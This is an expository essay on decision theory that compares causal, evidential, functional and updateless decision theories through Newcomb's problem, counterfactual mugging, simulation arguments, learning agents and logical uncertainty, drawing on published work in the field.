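Suppose the predictor never sees the program, but examined the programmer a year ago and forecast from her habits what kind of program she would write. Nothing she types today can change that forecast, so if she accepts CDT, she will write "take both", even if such forecasts are right 99 per cent of the time. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) makes the same point about a predictor who goes by the agent's genes. Committing to one box after the agent's birth has no effect on the forecast, so CDT advises against it. CDT would favour one-boxing only if the choice were made before birth and could determine the genes.

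A programmer who accepts EDT writes "take one box" in both cases, because writing it is evidence that the predictor expected her to, whether or not it caused the prediction.

| What the predictor examined | CDT programmer | Running CDT program | EDT programmer | Running EDT program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finished program | One box | Both | One box | One box |
| The programmer, before she wrote it | Both | Both | One box | One box |

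So when the box is closed, the programmer and the program prefer different actions only under CDT, and only when the programming comes before the forecast. The table also shows that "the policy with the highest expected utility ex ante" is ambiguous in the same way as "the expected utility of an action". Cooper and colleagues use the evidential sense, in which one-boxing is the best policy whatever the predictor examined. They note that the causal sense gives the same answer if the ex-ante standpoint is early enough for the policy to cause everything that depends on it.

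The date of programming matters in the same way when the agent faces a copy of itself instead of a predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) describe two identical programs that each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Someone who writes the code before it is copied should make it cooperate, so that both copies earn 2. Someone who can edit only one copy afterwards should make that copy defect, which gains it 1 whatever the other does. CDT recommends the right choice to both programmers. But a program that applies CDT when it runs reasons like the later programmer, even though nobody has edited either copy, so both copies defect and earn 1.

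### An agent that rewrites itself

A CDT agent that can edit its own code is both a programmer and a program. Suppose it can rewrite itself at noon and will meet two predictors that afternoon, one that scanned it at eleven and one that will scan it at one o'clock. New code that takes only one box from the one o'clock predictor raises the expected winnings there from $11,000 to $990,000. Nothing written at noon can change what the eleven o'clock predictor put in its box, so taking both boxes there adds $1,000. The agent therefore writes code that one-boxes with the one o'clock predictor and two-boxes with the eleven o'clock predictor, even if it is sure that the eleven o'clock predictor foresaw the rewriting, because that forecast is also in the past.

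The new program no longer follows CDT, but its behaviour depends on when CDT produced it. The online encyclopedia entry *Son of CDT*, on Arbital, describes such a program and says that the moment of its creation has "magical significance" for it. The program takes one box if the predictor examined the program itself, but two if the predictor examined the CDT agent that wrote it. If two agents started with identical code and goals but rewrote themselves an hour apart, they would always treat a scan taken between the two rewrites differently.

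Yudkowsky and Soares object that CDT recommends that an agent stop using CDT in future problems of this kind but keep using it in those already under way. They want a theory of rational choice to recommend its own use. They report that some causal decision theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, accept this inconsistency over time as rational. The cut-off at noon has a causal basis, because that is when the agent gained the power to influence later forecasts. But rewriting cannot bring a CDT agent to the policy that is best in the evidential sense, because the rewriting cannot influence earlier forecasts.

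Spohn (2012), in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, argues that CDT can recommend one box even at the last moment. He separates the decision from the act that carries it out. If the agent decided before the predictor examined it, the decision caused both the forecast and the act, so CDT applied to the decision recommends one box. In his analogy, abstaining from smoking doesn't help if a gene causes both the desire to smoke and lung cancer. But if the desire itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, it would be better not to have the desire.

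People may hear about the boxes only when they are standing in front of them, and Spohn concedes that this may be the weak part of his account. He answers that deliberating can reveal a commitment a person had all along, just as people were certain that no polar bears live in Africa before they ever asked themselves. Neal objects that people can reconsider a view and reach a quite different conclusion. Spohn's picture suits a deterministic program better than a person, because the code that settles the program's choice exists before the predictor reads it. But writing that code was the programmer's decision, and CDT already recommended one-boxing to her. It is still disputed whether the running program may treat that earlier decision as its own.

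### Could the program be the predictor's simulation?

A CDT program can also take one box if the predictor forecasts its choice by running a copy of it in a simulated room with simulated boxes. A program facing two boxes then can't tell whether it is the real one or the copy. If it is the copy, its choice causally determines whether the predictor fills the real box.

Cooper and colleagues calculate the average gain from one-boxing if the program considers both possibilities equally likely. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the program is the copy and loses $1,000 if it is the real one, so the average gain is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. One-boxing is better on average whenever the chance of being the copy is above one in 1,001. The argument holds only if the copy cares about what the real program wins. A programmer can ensure this by giving the program the goal of increasing the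 real account, whether it is the copy or the real one.

Neal accepts the argument when the predictor is almost never wrong. He argues that a predictor can be that accurate only by simulating a person's thoughts. He adds that the simulated person would be conscious and unable to tell that they were simulated, on a functionalist view of consciousness, which identifies a mind by how it works rather than what it is made of. CDT would then recommend one box. Using only CDT, Neal therefore takes both boxes if the predictor relies on statistics and one if it relies on simulation. If the simulations are somewhat unreliable and the predictor runs several, he finds that choosing at random may be best.

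If the predictor is right only 75 per cent of the time, a policy of one-boxing is worth 0.75 × $1,000,000 = $750,000, and a policy of two-boxing is worth 0.25 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $251,000. Cooper and colleagues model this predictor as tossing a fair coin. On heads, it ignores the program and fills the box at random. On tails, it simulates the program and fills the box if the copy takes one box. A one-boxer therefore finds the box full half the time on heads and every time on tails, or 75 per cent of the time overall, while a two-boxer finds it full 25 per cent of the time.

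A program facing the boxes could be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails. As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, thirding gives each situation a probability of 1/3. One-boxing therefore gains 1/3 × $1,000,000 − 2/3 × $1,000, or about $332,667, so CDT recommends the same action as the best policy. The program faces the boxes once after heads and twice after tails, an average of 1.5 times. Multiplying $332,667 by 1.5 gives $499,000, the difference in expected payoff between the two policies.

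One-boxing is also better under halving here. Halving keeps the probability of heads at 1/2, so the chance of being the copy is 1/4, and one-boxing gains 1/4 × $1,000,000 − 3/4 × $1,000 = $249,250. But the better action under halving is not always the better policy. If the transparent box holds $400,000 instead of $1,000, one-boxing is still worth more as a policy, at $750,000 against $650,000 for two-boxing. One-boxing is then better by about $66,667 under thirding but worse by $50,000 under halving.

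### How far the simulation argument extends

Many forecasts of an agent's choice don't come from running copies of the agent, so Cooper and colleagues ask whether a CDT agent can always be content with the best policy, given suitable beliefs about which part of the situation it might be. They describe a problem by how the behaviour of each other part, such as a predictor or a twin, varies with the agent's policy. If every such part copies the agent, Piccione and Rubinstein's result about the driver shows that an agent that expects to follow the best policy, and uses thirding, has no reason to depart from it.

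Cooper and colleagues extend this result in stages. In some problems, the dependence on the agent's policy is exactly what a predictor would produce by sampling the agent's action a fixed number of times and responding to the results. The agent can then treat each sample as a simulation and apply thirding to all of them. If the dependence is merely continuous, so that small changes in the policy have small effects, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely. Policies that pass the test in these approximations converge on the best policies for the real problem.

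If the dependence is also differentiable, no approximation is needed. The agent weights the possibility of being each part by how strongly that part responds to its policy. With these beliefs, a policy passes the causal test exactly when no small shift of probability towards any action would raise its ex-ante value, so every best policy passes.

Policies that are not best can meet it too. In one of the paper's examples, Dorothea and her twin Theodora are under arrest, and each must choose whether to cooperate with the other or defect. Theodora chooses twice, with no memory of the first time, and counts as cooperating only if she cooperates both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both twins cooperate, 2 if both defect, 5 if only she defects, and 0 if only she cooperates. Each time she chooses, Theodora behaves as if she had simulated Dorothea three times and followed the majority with probability 5/6.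 Dorothea therefore assigns probability 1/7 to being the real Dorothea and 6/7 to being one of the six simulations.

Three policies pass the test. Dorothea can always defect, which is worth about 2.08. She can cooperate with probability about 0.88, which is worth about 2.19 and is the best policy, or with probability about 0.36, which is worth about 1.68 and is the worst policy of all. An agent that knows only that it has no reason to change its plan may be following any of the three.

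The approach fails when the forecast depends discontinuously on the policy. Suppose a predictor poisons a bottle of wine if there is any chance that the agent will drink it. Drinking good wine is worth 1, not drinking is worth 0, and drinking poisoned wine is worth −100. The best policy is never to drink. But an agent that expects to follow this policy can be sure that the wine is good. If it is the real agent, it would gain 1 by drinking, and if it is part of the forecast, its choice makes no difference because the real agent won't drink anyway, so it wants to drink. Cooper and colleagues prove that no way of assigning self-locating beliefs avoids this conflict, provided that the agent gives some probability to being the real agent, thinks its choice matters in that case, and gives no probability to situations that cannot arise under its policy.

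The proof needs a predictor who can tell a probability of zero from one in a billion. A predictor who only watched the agent, or ran it a limited number of times, couldn't do that, so the dependence would be continuous. A predictor who can analyse the code might manage it for a simple program.

### What a learning program settles on

A program may also acquire its policy by trial and error. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study value-based reinforcement learning, in which a program estimates the reward that follows each action and comes to choose the action with the highest estimate. They let the rewards depend on the program's policy as well as its actions. In one of their examples, other drivers may cut in front of a self-driving car more often if they learn that cars of its type always drive carefully. They do this because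 of the car's policy, not because of what it does on a particular day.

If a learner's estimates of each action's value become accurate and it eventually chooses only the actions with the highest estimates, it can provably settle only on a "ratifiable" policy. A policy is ratifiable if every action it uses is the best available, given that the agent follows that policy. CDT applies the same test to a plan, but the result holds even if nobody has programmed the learner to reason causally.

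In this version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds 5 and the opaque box holds either 10 or nothing. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not the action it will take on a particular round, and fills the opaque box with a probability equal to the learner's probability of one-boxing. If the learner one-boxes 90 per cent of the time, the opaque box is full 90 per cent of the time, so one-boxing earns 9 on average and two-boxing earns 14. This difference leads the learner to take both boxes more often. The predictor then fills the opaque box less often, but two-boxing still earns 5 more than one-boxing. If the learner settles on always taking both boxes, it earns 5 per round, whereas a program that always took one box would earn 10.

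The learner's data are always accurate, but the learner compares two actions under the same forecast, while the programmer wants to compare two policies, each with its own forecast. The result changes if the predictor can foresee each individual choice, including the random ones the learner makes to explore. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary learning problem, in which such learners do find the best policy. They consider their own version more realistic for AI because a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, and someone who knows its source code can still predict how often it will take each action.

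The theorem also depends on how much the learner explores. A learner that stops trying two-boxing never collects the observations that would lead it away from one-boxing, and under a weaker form of the theorem it can then keep one-boxing.

Some learners never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, another of the paper's examples, Death has gone to whichever of two cities he expects the agent to be in. The only ratifiable policy, which is also the best one, is to choose each city half the time. A common kind of learner takes the action that looks best nearly all the time and explores occasionally, so it never mixes evenly and its policy can't converge.

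### Opening the boxes

Suppose now that both boxes are transparent. The program sees whether the large box is full before it chooses, so it can receive two different inputs, and a policy must specify an action for each. The description of the problem must also specify exactly what the predictor forecasts. It can't simply be whether the program will take one box, because a program that takes both boxes when the large one is full, and only the large one when it is empty, would falsify any such forecast.

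In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the predictor fills the large box if it predicts that the program would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box full. The predictor could instead fill the large box only if it predicts that the program would leave the $1,000 behind on seeing the large box empty, and so go away with nothing. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, the four policies have the following expected winnings.

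| Policy | Predictor asks about a full box | Predictor asks about an empty box |
|---|---|---|
| One box either way | $990,000 | $990,000 |
| One if full, both if empty | $990,010 | $10,990 |
| Both if full, one if empty | $10,010 | $990,990 |
| Both either way | $11,000 | $11,000 |

CDT and EDT give the same answers in both versions. If the program sees that the large box is full, it can get $1,001,000 by taking both boxes or $1,000,000 by taking one, so it takes both. If it sees that the large box is empty, it can get $1,000 or nothing, so it again takes both. EDT no longer recommends the one-boxing that the programmer prefers, because it did so only when the choice was evidence about the contents, and the program can now see them. A program that follows either theory has the policy in the bottom row.

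If the predictor predicts what the program would do on seeing the large box full, the best policy is to take only that box when it is full and both boxes when it is empty. An empty box means that the predictor has made a mistake, and nothing further depends on the program's choice, so it might as well take the $1,000. If the predictor instead predicts what the program would do on seeing the large box empty, the best policy is to take both boxes when it is full and leave the $1,000 when it is empty. Leaving the $1,000 looks worse than anything in the closed problem, since the program gives up money it can see and receives nothing. But it does this only when the predictor has erred, one time in a hundred, and being disposed to do it is what fills the box the other 99 times.

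In the closed problem, the policy affected only the facts behind the input, but here it also affects which input the program receives. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would therefore pay for a blindfold, since it expects to do worse after seeing the contents. They regard this as a defect, because information that one can always ignore should not be harmful.

The simulation argument can lead the running program to the same choices as the best policy. Suppose the predictor runs a copy of the program and shows it a simulated box. If the simulated box is full, a program that sees a full box may be the copy and has a reason to take only that box, while a program that sees an empty box must be real and can safely take both. If the simulated box is empty, a program that sees an empty box has a reason to take only that box, and one that sees a full box can safely take both. This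 fits Cooper and colleagues' extension to problems with several inputs, in which the agent considers each input separately and holds the rest of its policy fixed. The argument works only if the program is unsure whether the box it sees is real, because a program that is certain it is looking at a real million dollars has no causal reason to leave the $1,000.

### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory (FDT) for a program with no such doubts. An agent following FDT chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision function, the procedure that turns its beliefs and goals into an action, wherever somebody computes or predicts that output. While a CDT agent considers what would happen if this act were different, an FDT agent considers what would happen if the function gave a different output on this input, and lets everything that depends on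 that output change too.

Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) explain the dependence between agent and predictor with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, yet if both work properly they must show the same number. A good predictor is related to the agent in the same way, because it uses a model of the agent's decision function to work out what that function will do. FDT therefore takes one box when the agent cannot see what the predictor has put inside. It also takes one box on seeing both boxes full, if the predictor based its forecast on what the agent would do in that case, because a different output on that input would have meant a different forecast.

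FDT doesn't treat every correlation like this. The parasite that makes people both ill and fond of kittens doesn't compute anybody's decision function, so under FDT, as under CDT, one may as well pet the kitten. An EDT agent refrains from petting and one-boxes when the box is closed. A CDT agent pets and two-boxes, while an FDT agent can pet and one-box. When the box is open, an FDT agent leaves the $1,000 that CDT and EDT agents would take. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that CDT and EDT agents would have bound themselves in advance to leave it, and that an agent should be able to act that way without being bound. Whether the higher winnings show that FDT is the right theory is a separate question. A related theory, updateless decision theory (UDT), chooses the whole policy by the prior, and the form of FDT that Yudkowsky and Soares prefer also compares policies rather than single actions.

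The main objection to FDT is that it asks the agent to suppose mathematical impossibilities. If a deterministic function takes one box on a given input, supposing that it takes both is like supposing that 6288 + 1048 is not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that no satisfactory account of reasoning from such suppositions exists, and call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT. They consider the difficulty technical, arguing that mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be contradictions, and that an FDT agent needs to answer only narrow questions, such as how a predictor's forecast would change.

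Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), thinks there is a deeper difficulty in supposing that FDT gives an answer it does not in fact give. In ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. If FDT in fact takes one box, the supposition that it takes both implies that the large box is empty, but also that it is full and that it contains a round square. An agent that supposes something arithmetic rules out, while remaining certain of elementary arithmetic, also no longer has coherent probabilities. It is also unclear whether supposing that FDT answers this problem differently means supposing that it answers other problems differently too. If so, FDT might recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in another problem.

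In one of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children and knows that it would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he prefers a miserable life to none. So FDT recommends having children. A causal programmer who wrote instructions for the man after his birth would tell him not to, because the instructions could not affect his father's earlier choice. FDT differs because it evaluates an output as though it could settle every past and future use of the same function, including those that no programmer working today could affect.

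The programmer never has to suppose a mathematical falsehood, because before she writes the code, the program could take one box or both, and she can work out the forecast for each. A finished program does have to suppose one when it evaluates what would follow from an output it doesn't give. Schwarz suggests replacing FDT's supposition with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A in the present decision problem". This could easily be true or false, since agents of both kinds are possible.

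Yudkowsky and Soares consider a similar idea, that the agent imagines using a different decision function, and conclude that it doesn't avoid the problem. The predictor read the agent's actual code, so the agent must also imagine that everyone who predicted that code had predicted something else. Schwarz's supposition can avoid this if the agent imagines having been a different program from the start, so that the predictor read that program's code instead. The running program would then compare what different programs earn, as the programmer did before she wrote it.

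## Counterfactual mugging: paying after a lost coin toss

With transparent boxes, the best policy can make a program give up $1,000 that it can see, but only on the rare occasions when the predictor errs. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a case in which the best policy gives money away half the time, even though the predictor makes no mistakes. An honest predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the predictor asks the agent for $100 and offers nothing in return. If it lands heads, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

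Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After tails, paying costs $100 and earns nothing. The low price makes paying look easier than it is. If the agent values every dollar equally, paying is the better policy at any price below $10,000. At a price of $9,900, the agent should still pay after tails, even though the policy's expected value before the toss is only $50.

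In the clinic example, the ex-ante and ex-post choices differed because the insurer made the bonus for a positive result depend on what the rule prescribed for a negative one. Here the payoff after heads depends on what the policy prescribes after tails. As in the driver example, the best plan is not time consistent, because an agent that planned to pay would prefer to refuse once it saw tails. An agent that planned to refuse would still prefer to refuse, but its plan is worth $4,950 less in expectation.

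### Why CDT and EDT both refuse

In Newcomb's problem with a closed box, the program and its programmer disagree only under CDT. In counterfactual mugging, however, both CDT and EDT recommend that the program refuse to pay after tails. CDT recommends refusing because handing over $100 has no effect on the coin. EDT can recommend an act merely because it is evidence of a good outcome, but an agent that knows the coin landed tails also knows that it will get no prize, whatever it does, so paying is evidence only of losing $100.

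The theories still differ about what a programmer should write beforehand.

| When the programmer writes the code | CDT programmer | EDT programmer |
|---|---|---|
| Before the predictor examines the program | Pay | Pay |
| After the examination, before she knows how the coin landed | Refuse | Pay |
| After she knows that it landed tails | Refuse | Refuse |

A CDT programmer writes "pay" only if her code can still influence the forecast, while an EDT programmer writes it as long as she hasn't learned the result of the coin toss. Under either theory, a programmer who chooses early enough prefers that the program pay, but the running program prefers to refuse.

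As in Newcomb's problem, the conflict can disappear if the predictor makes its forecast by running a copy of the agent. After heads, the predictor would tell the copy that the coin had landed tails and see whether it paid. An agent that hears "tails" could then be either the real agent after tails or the copy after heads. If it considers these equally likely and cares about the real agent's money, paying has an expected gain of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100, the same $4,950, so even CDT recommends paying. An agent that is sure it is the real one still faces the conflict.

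### How an updateless program decides

In *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai (2009) proposed what became known as updateless decision theory (UDT). Dai considers an AI that must choose an output and has access to its own source code, $S$, and a string, $X$, that holds all its memories and sensory data. The AI compares outputs by working out what would follow if $S$ returned each one when given $X$. Any process that runs $S$ on $X$, or computes the same thing by other means, would receive that output. Dai treats the physical universe as one such process. If the AI is unsure which universe it is in, it keeps a list of candidates, each with a prior probability.

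In the case of the coin, the calculation goes as follows.

1. The program receives the input "the coin landed tails, please pay $100".
2. It searches its candidate worlds for every place where something computes its answer to this input. In the tails world, the program itself does so. In the heads world, the predictor does so when it makes its forecast.
3. It works out how each world would go under each answer. Dai gives the program $100 to start with. If the answer is "pay", it ends with nothing in the tails world and $10,100 in the heads world. If the answer is "refuse", it ends with $100 in both.
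4. It weights the two worlds by the prior, at one half each. Paying is worth $5,050 and refusing $100, so it pays.

The program uses the input only to identify which answer it is choosing, so it never sets the probability of heads to zero. Paying is better as long as it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point, so a predictor that is right 51 per cent of the time is accurate enough.

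Such a program usually acts as if it had updated. Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the program states the probability that the next ball is red, and a logarithmic rule scores its forecasts. Suppose the first ball was red. In the orders that begin with a white ball, the program never makes a forecast after a red first ball, so its answer makes no difference there. In the orders that begin with red, the next ball is red four times in nine. The answer 4/9 therefore has the highest average score, and it is also what Bayesian updating gives. The mugging is different because something in the heads world depends on the program's answer to "tails".

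Soares and Fallenstein name the philosopher David Gauthier as a forerunner of UDT, since he argued in 1994 for choosing among global policies. They add that in 2010 Christopher Meacham proposed a procedure similar to Dai's. They also argue that an agent that selects policies can always select the policy of acting on its updated beliefs, whereas an agent that updates cannot always act as if it had selected a policy. Choosing by policy can therefore never do worse, as measured by the prior. Dai's first version of UDT chose only the answer to the input received, and he later revised it to choose the whole policy at once.

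A comment under Dai's post explains the idea with a hypothetical table. With enough time and computing power, the program's creator could have written down the best output for every input. The program should work out what the table's entry would have been for the input it has received. Because the creator would have written the table before the toss, that entry would have been "pay".

The scenario in *Counterfactual Mugging* is deliberately strange, but the same structure appears wherever someone has to keep a secret. *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses a card game. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it. Bob can predict how she plays but can't see her. He then states his probability, $p$, that the card is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If she has drawn a low card, she can show it and lose nothing. But if she always shows low cards, Bob knows that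 a hidden card is high, so she loses a dollar whenever she draws a high card, for an average loss of 50 cents. If she always hides her card, Bob says one half and she loses 25 cents every time. Hiding a low card therefore costs her 25 cents, while the same policy would have saved her 75 cents if she had drawn a high card, which she knows she didn't.

### The case for refusing

After the coin lands tails, nothing the agent does can earn it the $10,000 prize. Nesov rules out the usual alternative reasons to pay. The predictor will never come back, so paying does not build a reputation. The agent had no chance to commit itself to paying beforehand, for instance by signing a contract to forfeit $1,000 to a third party if it refused. Nesov also supposes that the coin is deterministic and lands the same way in nearly all the parallel worlds of quantum mechanics, so hardly any other version of the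 agent collects the prize.

People who defend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem often say that rational agents should win, and that a theory which leaves its followers poorer must be wrong. One-boxers do end up richer, but in counterfactual mugging, the agent that refuses to pay after tails has more money than the one that pays. Nesov asks whether handing over $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit can count as winning. The appeal to commitment, which supports one-boxing, also favours refusing here. An agent that takes one box as though it had committed itself to do so finds the million, because for the predictor's purposes it had. But if an agent refuses after tails, it learns that it was never committed to paying, and it keeps its $100.

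One defender of paying asks people to imagine the predictor telling them that the coin landed heads but they get nothing, because it foresaw that they would have refused to pay if the coin had landed tails. The defender argues that they would then wish they were the kind of person who pays, and that anyone who wants to be that kind of person has to pay when asked. A refuser can agree that they would have this wish after heads and still reject the conclusion, because the person being asked for money knows that the coin landed tails.

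Another participant offers an everyday comparison. A man is out when a lottery van calls at his house with its last two tickets, which cost $100 each. One of them wins $10,000. His neighbour buys a ticket for him, and it loses. Most people would probably repay the neighbour, since the ticket had an expected value of $5,000 when he bought it. But the man also wants to keep the friendship and have the neighbour do such favours again, and his chance of winning didn't depend on whether he would have repaid the $100 after losing. People's willingness to repay a neighbour is therefore weak evidence that one should pay a predictor.

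An agent can refuse to pay without being inconsistent over time. In the discussion of Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), Sylvester Kollin points out that a "sophisticated" agent, which plans around what it expects to do later, foresees that it will refuse, so it never plans to pay and never breaks a plan. Wei Dai replies that such an agent would still rewrite itself before the toss, if it could, into one that pays. Its actions are consistent, but it does not endorse its own way of deciding. Whether that is a fault depends on whether a decision theory should recommend itself, which is also what supporters and critics of CDT disagree about in Newcomb's problem.

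### A coin that rewards payers on both sides

A symmetric version, the "counterfactual prisoner's dilemma", removes the bad luck. However the coin lands, the predictor announces the result and asks for $100. It then pays $10,000 if it foresees that the agent would also have paid on the opposite result. As in counterfactual mugging, being willing to pay on one result earns the prize only if the coin lands the other way.

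| Policy | Result if heads | Result if tails | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pay | $9,900 | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 | $4,950 |
| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 | $4,950 |
| Never pay | $0 | $0 | $0 |

An agent that always pays ends up $9,900 ahead of one that never does, and it knows this before and after the toss. But if an agent sees heads and holds fixed what it would have done after tails, refusing saves it $100 whatever it would have done. The same reasoning applies after tails, so an agent that reasons this way is certain to get nothing. The side that did not come up still matters, because what the agent receives depends on what it would have done if the coin had landed that way.

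An agent that refuses to pay in Nesov's version can still pay in this one. Heads and tails differ only in name, so an agent that sees heads can expect that it would have acted the same way after tails. Paying is therefore evidence that it would also have paid after tails, and so that it will receive $10,000 in the actual world. EDT recommends paying for this reason, without giving any weight to a world in which the coin landed differently. In Nesov's version, the agent can't receive any money after tails, so it refuses.

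In a less symmetric version, the agent is asked for $200 after tails and $100 after heads. Always paying still leaves it ahead, by $9,800 after tails and $9,900 after heads. But the two decisions are no longer the same, so the agent has less reason to infer one from the other and must consider its whole policy to be sure of the money. This is a good argument for evaluating policies rather than single actions, but an agent could accept it while caring only about what it will actually receive. Paying in Nesov's case requires the further premise that heads should keep its weight of one half after the agent learns that the coin landed tails.

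### Which moment's beliefs count?

That weight comes from the prior, and which prior to use is unclear. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) asks where the one half in the calculation comes from. The agent hears about the toss and its result in the same conversation, so it may never have known about the game while giving each side an equal chance. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, observes that people who apply UDT to this case reconstruct the prior themselves. In the story the coin has already landed tails, but they give the program a prior on which it might land either way.

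If a programmer supplies the prior, her own beliefs determine whether the program pays. A programmer who works before the toss gains $4,950 on average by installing a prior of one half for each side. A programmer who already knows that the coin landed tails has no reason to do so. She can install a prior that makes tails certain, and her program will then refuse to pay while following UDT exactly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) argues that when a designer gives an agent a prior, the prior is just another part of the algorithm, so it makes little sense to judge the agent's policy by it. The paper uses the designer's beliefs instead.

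The prior must also cover predictors that are not in the story. One reader of Nesov's post imagined a second predictor, which never asks for anything and pays $10,000 to any agent that would have refused the first. If an agent meets the second predictor with probability $q$ and the first otherwise, a policy of paying is worth $4,950(1-q)$ dollars and a policy of refusing is worth $10,000q$ dollars. Paying is better only if $q$ is below about 33 per cent. Other participants replied that one could equally imagine a third predictor that rewards agents for paying, and that the first predictor's existence is no longer in doubt once it has appeared. But an updateless agent may not use that appearance to change its probabilities. To justify paying, it has to rely on a prior judgement that predictors who reward paying are more likely than those who reward refusing, or that they pay more.

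### When the coin is a digit of pi

Suppose the predictor computes the millionth digit of pi instead of tossing a coin, and pays if the digit is odd but asks for $100 if it is even. An agent that hasn't computed the digit might give each possibility a probability of one half, though only one is mathematically possible. Uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows is called logical uncertainty. A coin that landed tails could have landed heads, but if the digit is even, a world in which it is odd contains a contradiction.

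*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes logical induction, one way to assign probabilities in such cases. It gives mathematical sentences prices, as if they were stocks, while a process of deduction gradually reveals more theorems. The price on a given day represents the confidence of an agent that has thought for that long. UDT can then choose from a series of priors, one for each amount of thinking.

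*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) turns this into a problem about a programmer and a program. An AI that cannot compute the digit has to write a program that can. The program will face the predictor, and the AI will get the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay if asked. Writing "pay" amounts to a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even, so an AI that gives odd and even equal probability writes "pay". The program must then hand over the $100 even if the digit is as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. The programmer and the program can have the same goals and the same observations, and differ only in how much they can calculate.

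According to *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), an agent too "stupid" to compute the outcome should agree to pay. How far this extends is less clear. A reader of *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) asks whether one would still pay if the 10,000th decimal digit of pi were replaced with the 10,000th positive integer, or with the number 0. Few people would pay $100 on the grounds that zero might have been odd, but UDT doesn't specify when a mathematical fact becomes too obvious to ignore.

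Another objection, raised in the discussion of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, is that the problem has no definite meaning if the agent checks the digit itself. If the digit is odd, the predictor must forecast what the agent would have done after verifying that it was even, but no correct verification could have shown that. The predictor could instead determine what the agent would do if merely told that the digit was even, by running the agent's code on that message. That question has an answer, but it changes the problem to one about how the agent treats a report it might be able to refute.

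The stakes are higher in Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty*. An agent that cares only about paperclips wakes up in charge of a universe that can produce either 10¹⁰ paperclips or 10²⁰ staples. The predictor says it arranged this because the millionth digit of pi is odd. If the digit had been even, an agent that cares only about staples would have been in charge of a universe that could produce either 10²⁰ paperclips or 10¹⁰ staples. The first agent checks the digit and confirms that it is odd. A staple-maker then asks for control, arguing that they would have agreed to swap before either of them knew the digit. At the even odds they would have assigned then, swapping gives the first agent an expected 10²⁰/2 paperclips, while keeping control gives it only 10¹⁰/2. But the agent would now be giving up every paperclip it can make in exchange for paperclips in a logically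 impossible world.

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Demski (2017) proposes a compromise that a machine could in principle carry out. The agent runs a logical inductor for a short time and uses its rough beliefs to choose a policy for how to act on what it learns later. It then runs the inductor for much longer and follows that policy. If the digit is too hard to compute in the short time, the agent chooses a policy of paying. If the digit is easy to compute, the agent already knows it when choosing the policy and refuses to pay if it is even.

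This gives sensible answers for both the millionth digit of pi and the number 0, but only if the short time is the right length. An agent that chooses too early still has chaotic beliefs and may settle on a foolish policy, while one that chooses too late already knows things it would have done better to ignore. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it doesn't specify when to choose. In the comments, Richard Ngo suggests adding an earlier stage in which the agent decides how to use its early beliefs. Soto replies that this only moves the problem to the earlier stage, where the agent has the least knowledge.

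### The cost of keeping a bad prior

An agent that never revises its prior can keep losing out because of a mistake in it. Demski imagines a prior that gives a 50 per cent chance of being born on Earth and a 50 per cent chance of being born in "Lizard World", whose inhabitants reward any agent whose policy is to act on updated beliefs. Suppose an agent with this prior lives on Earth and meets Nesov's predictor. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, an agent following UDT will refuse to pay, however much evidence it gathers that there are no lizards. The usual claim that a UDT agent pays in Nesov's case assumes that nothing else in the prior affects the decision. This is a large assumption for an agent that has to learn about the world, because learning requires a broad prior, which gives some probability to many strange worlds.

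In another of Demski's examples, the prior is reasonable, but continuing to act on it becomes hard to accept. The predictor returns every week and asks for another $100, explaining that it is still using the first toss. Had the coin landed heads, it would have paid the agent $10,000 every week instead. An updateless agent keeps paying forever, because its prior has not changed and so its calculation gives the same result each time. After two years it has paid $10,400 for the sake of an outcome that it knew from the start had not happened. If paying was right in the first week, it is hard to say why it would be wrong in the hundredth. Demski expects that many people who accept the first payment will still begin to feel foolish.

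Soto argues that these difficulties reflect a trade-off that no agent can escape. Knowing the digit of pi may help an agent in many situations that it cannot foresee. But if the agent lets its answer to the predictor depend on the digit, it will refuse to pay when the digit is even, and so forfeit a prize that it valued before it knew the digit. The agent can try to settle in advance which actions may depend on which information, but it has to do so using the beliefs it holds before learning anything, which it has least reason to trust.

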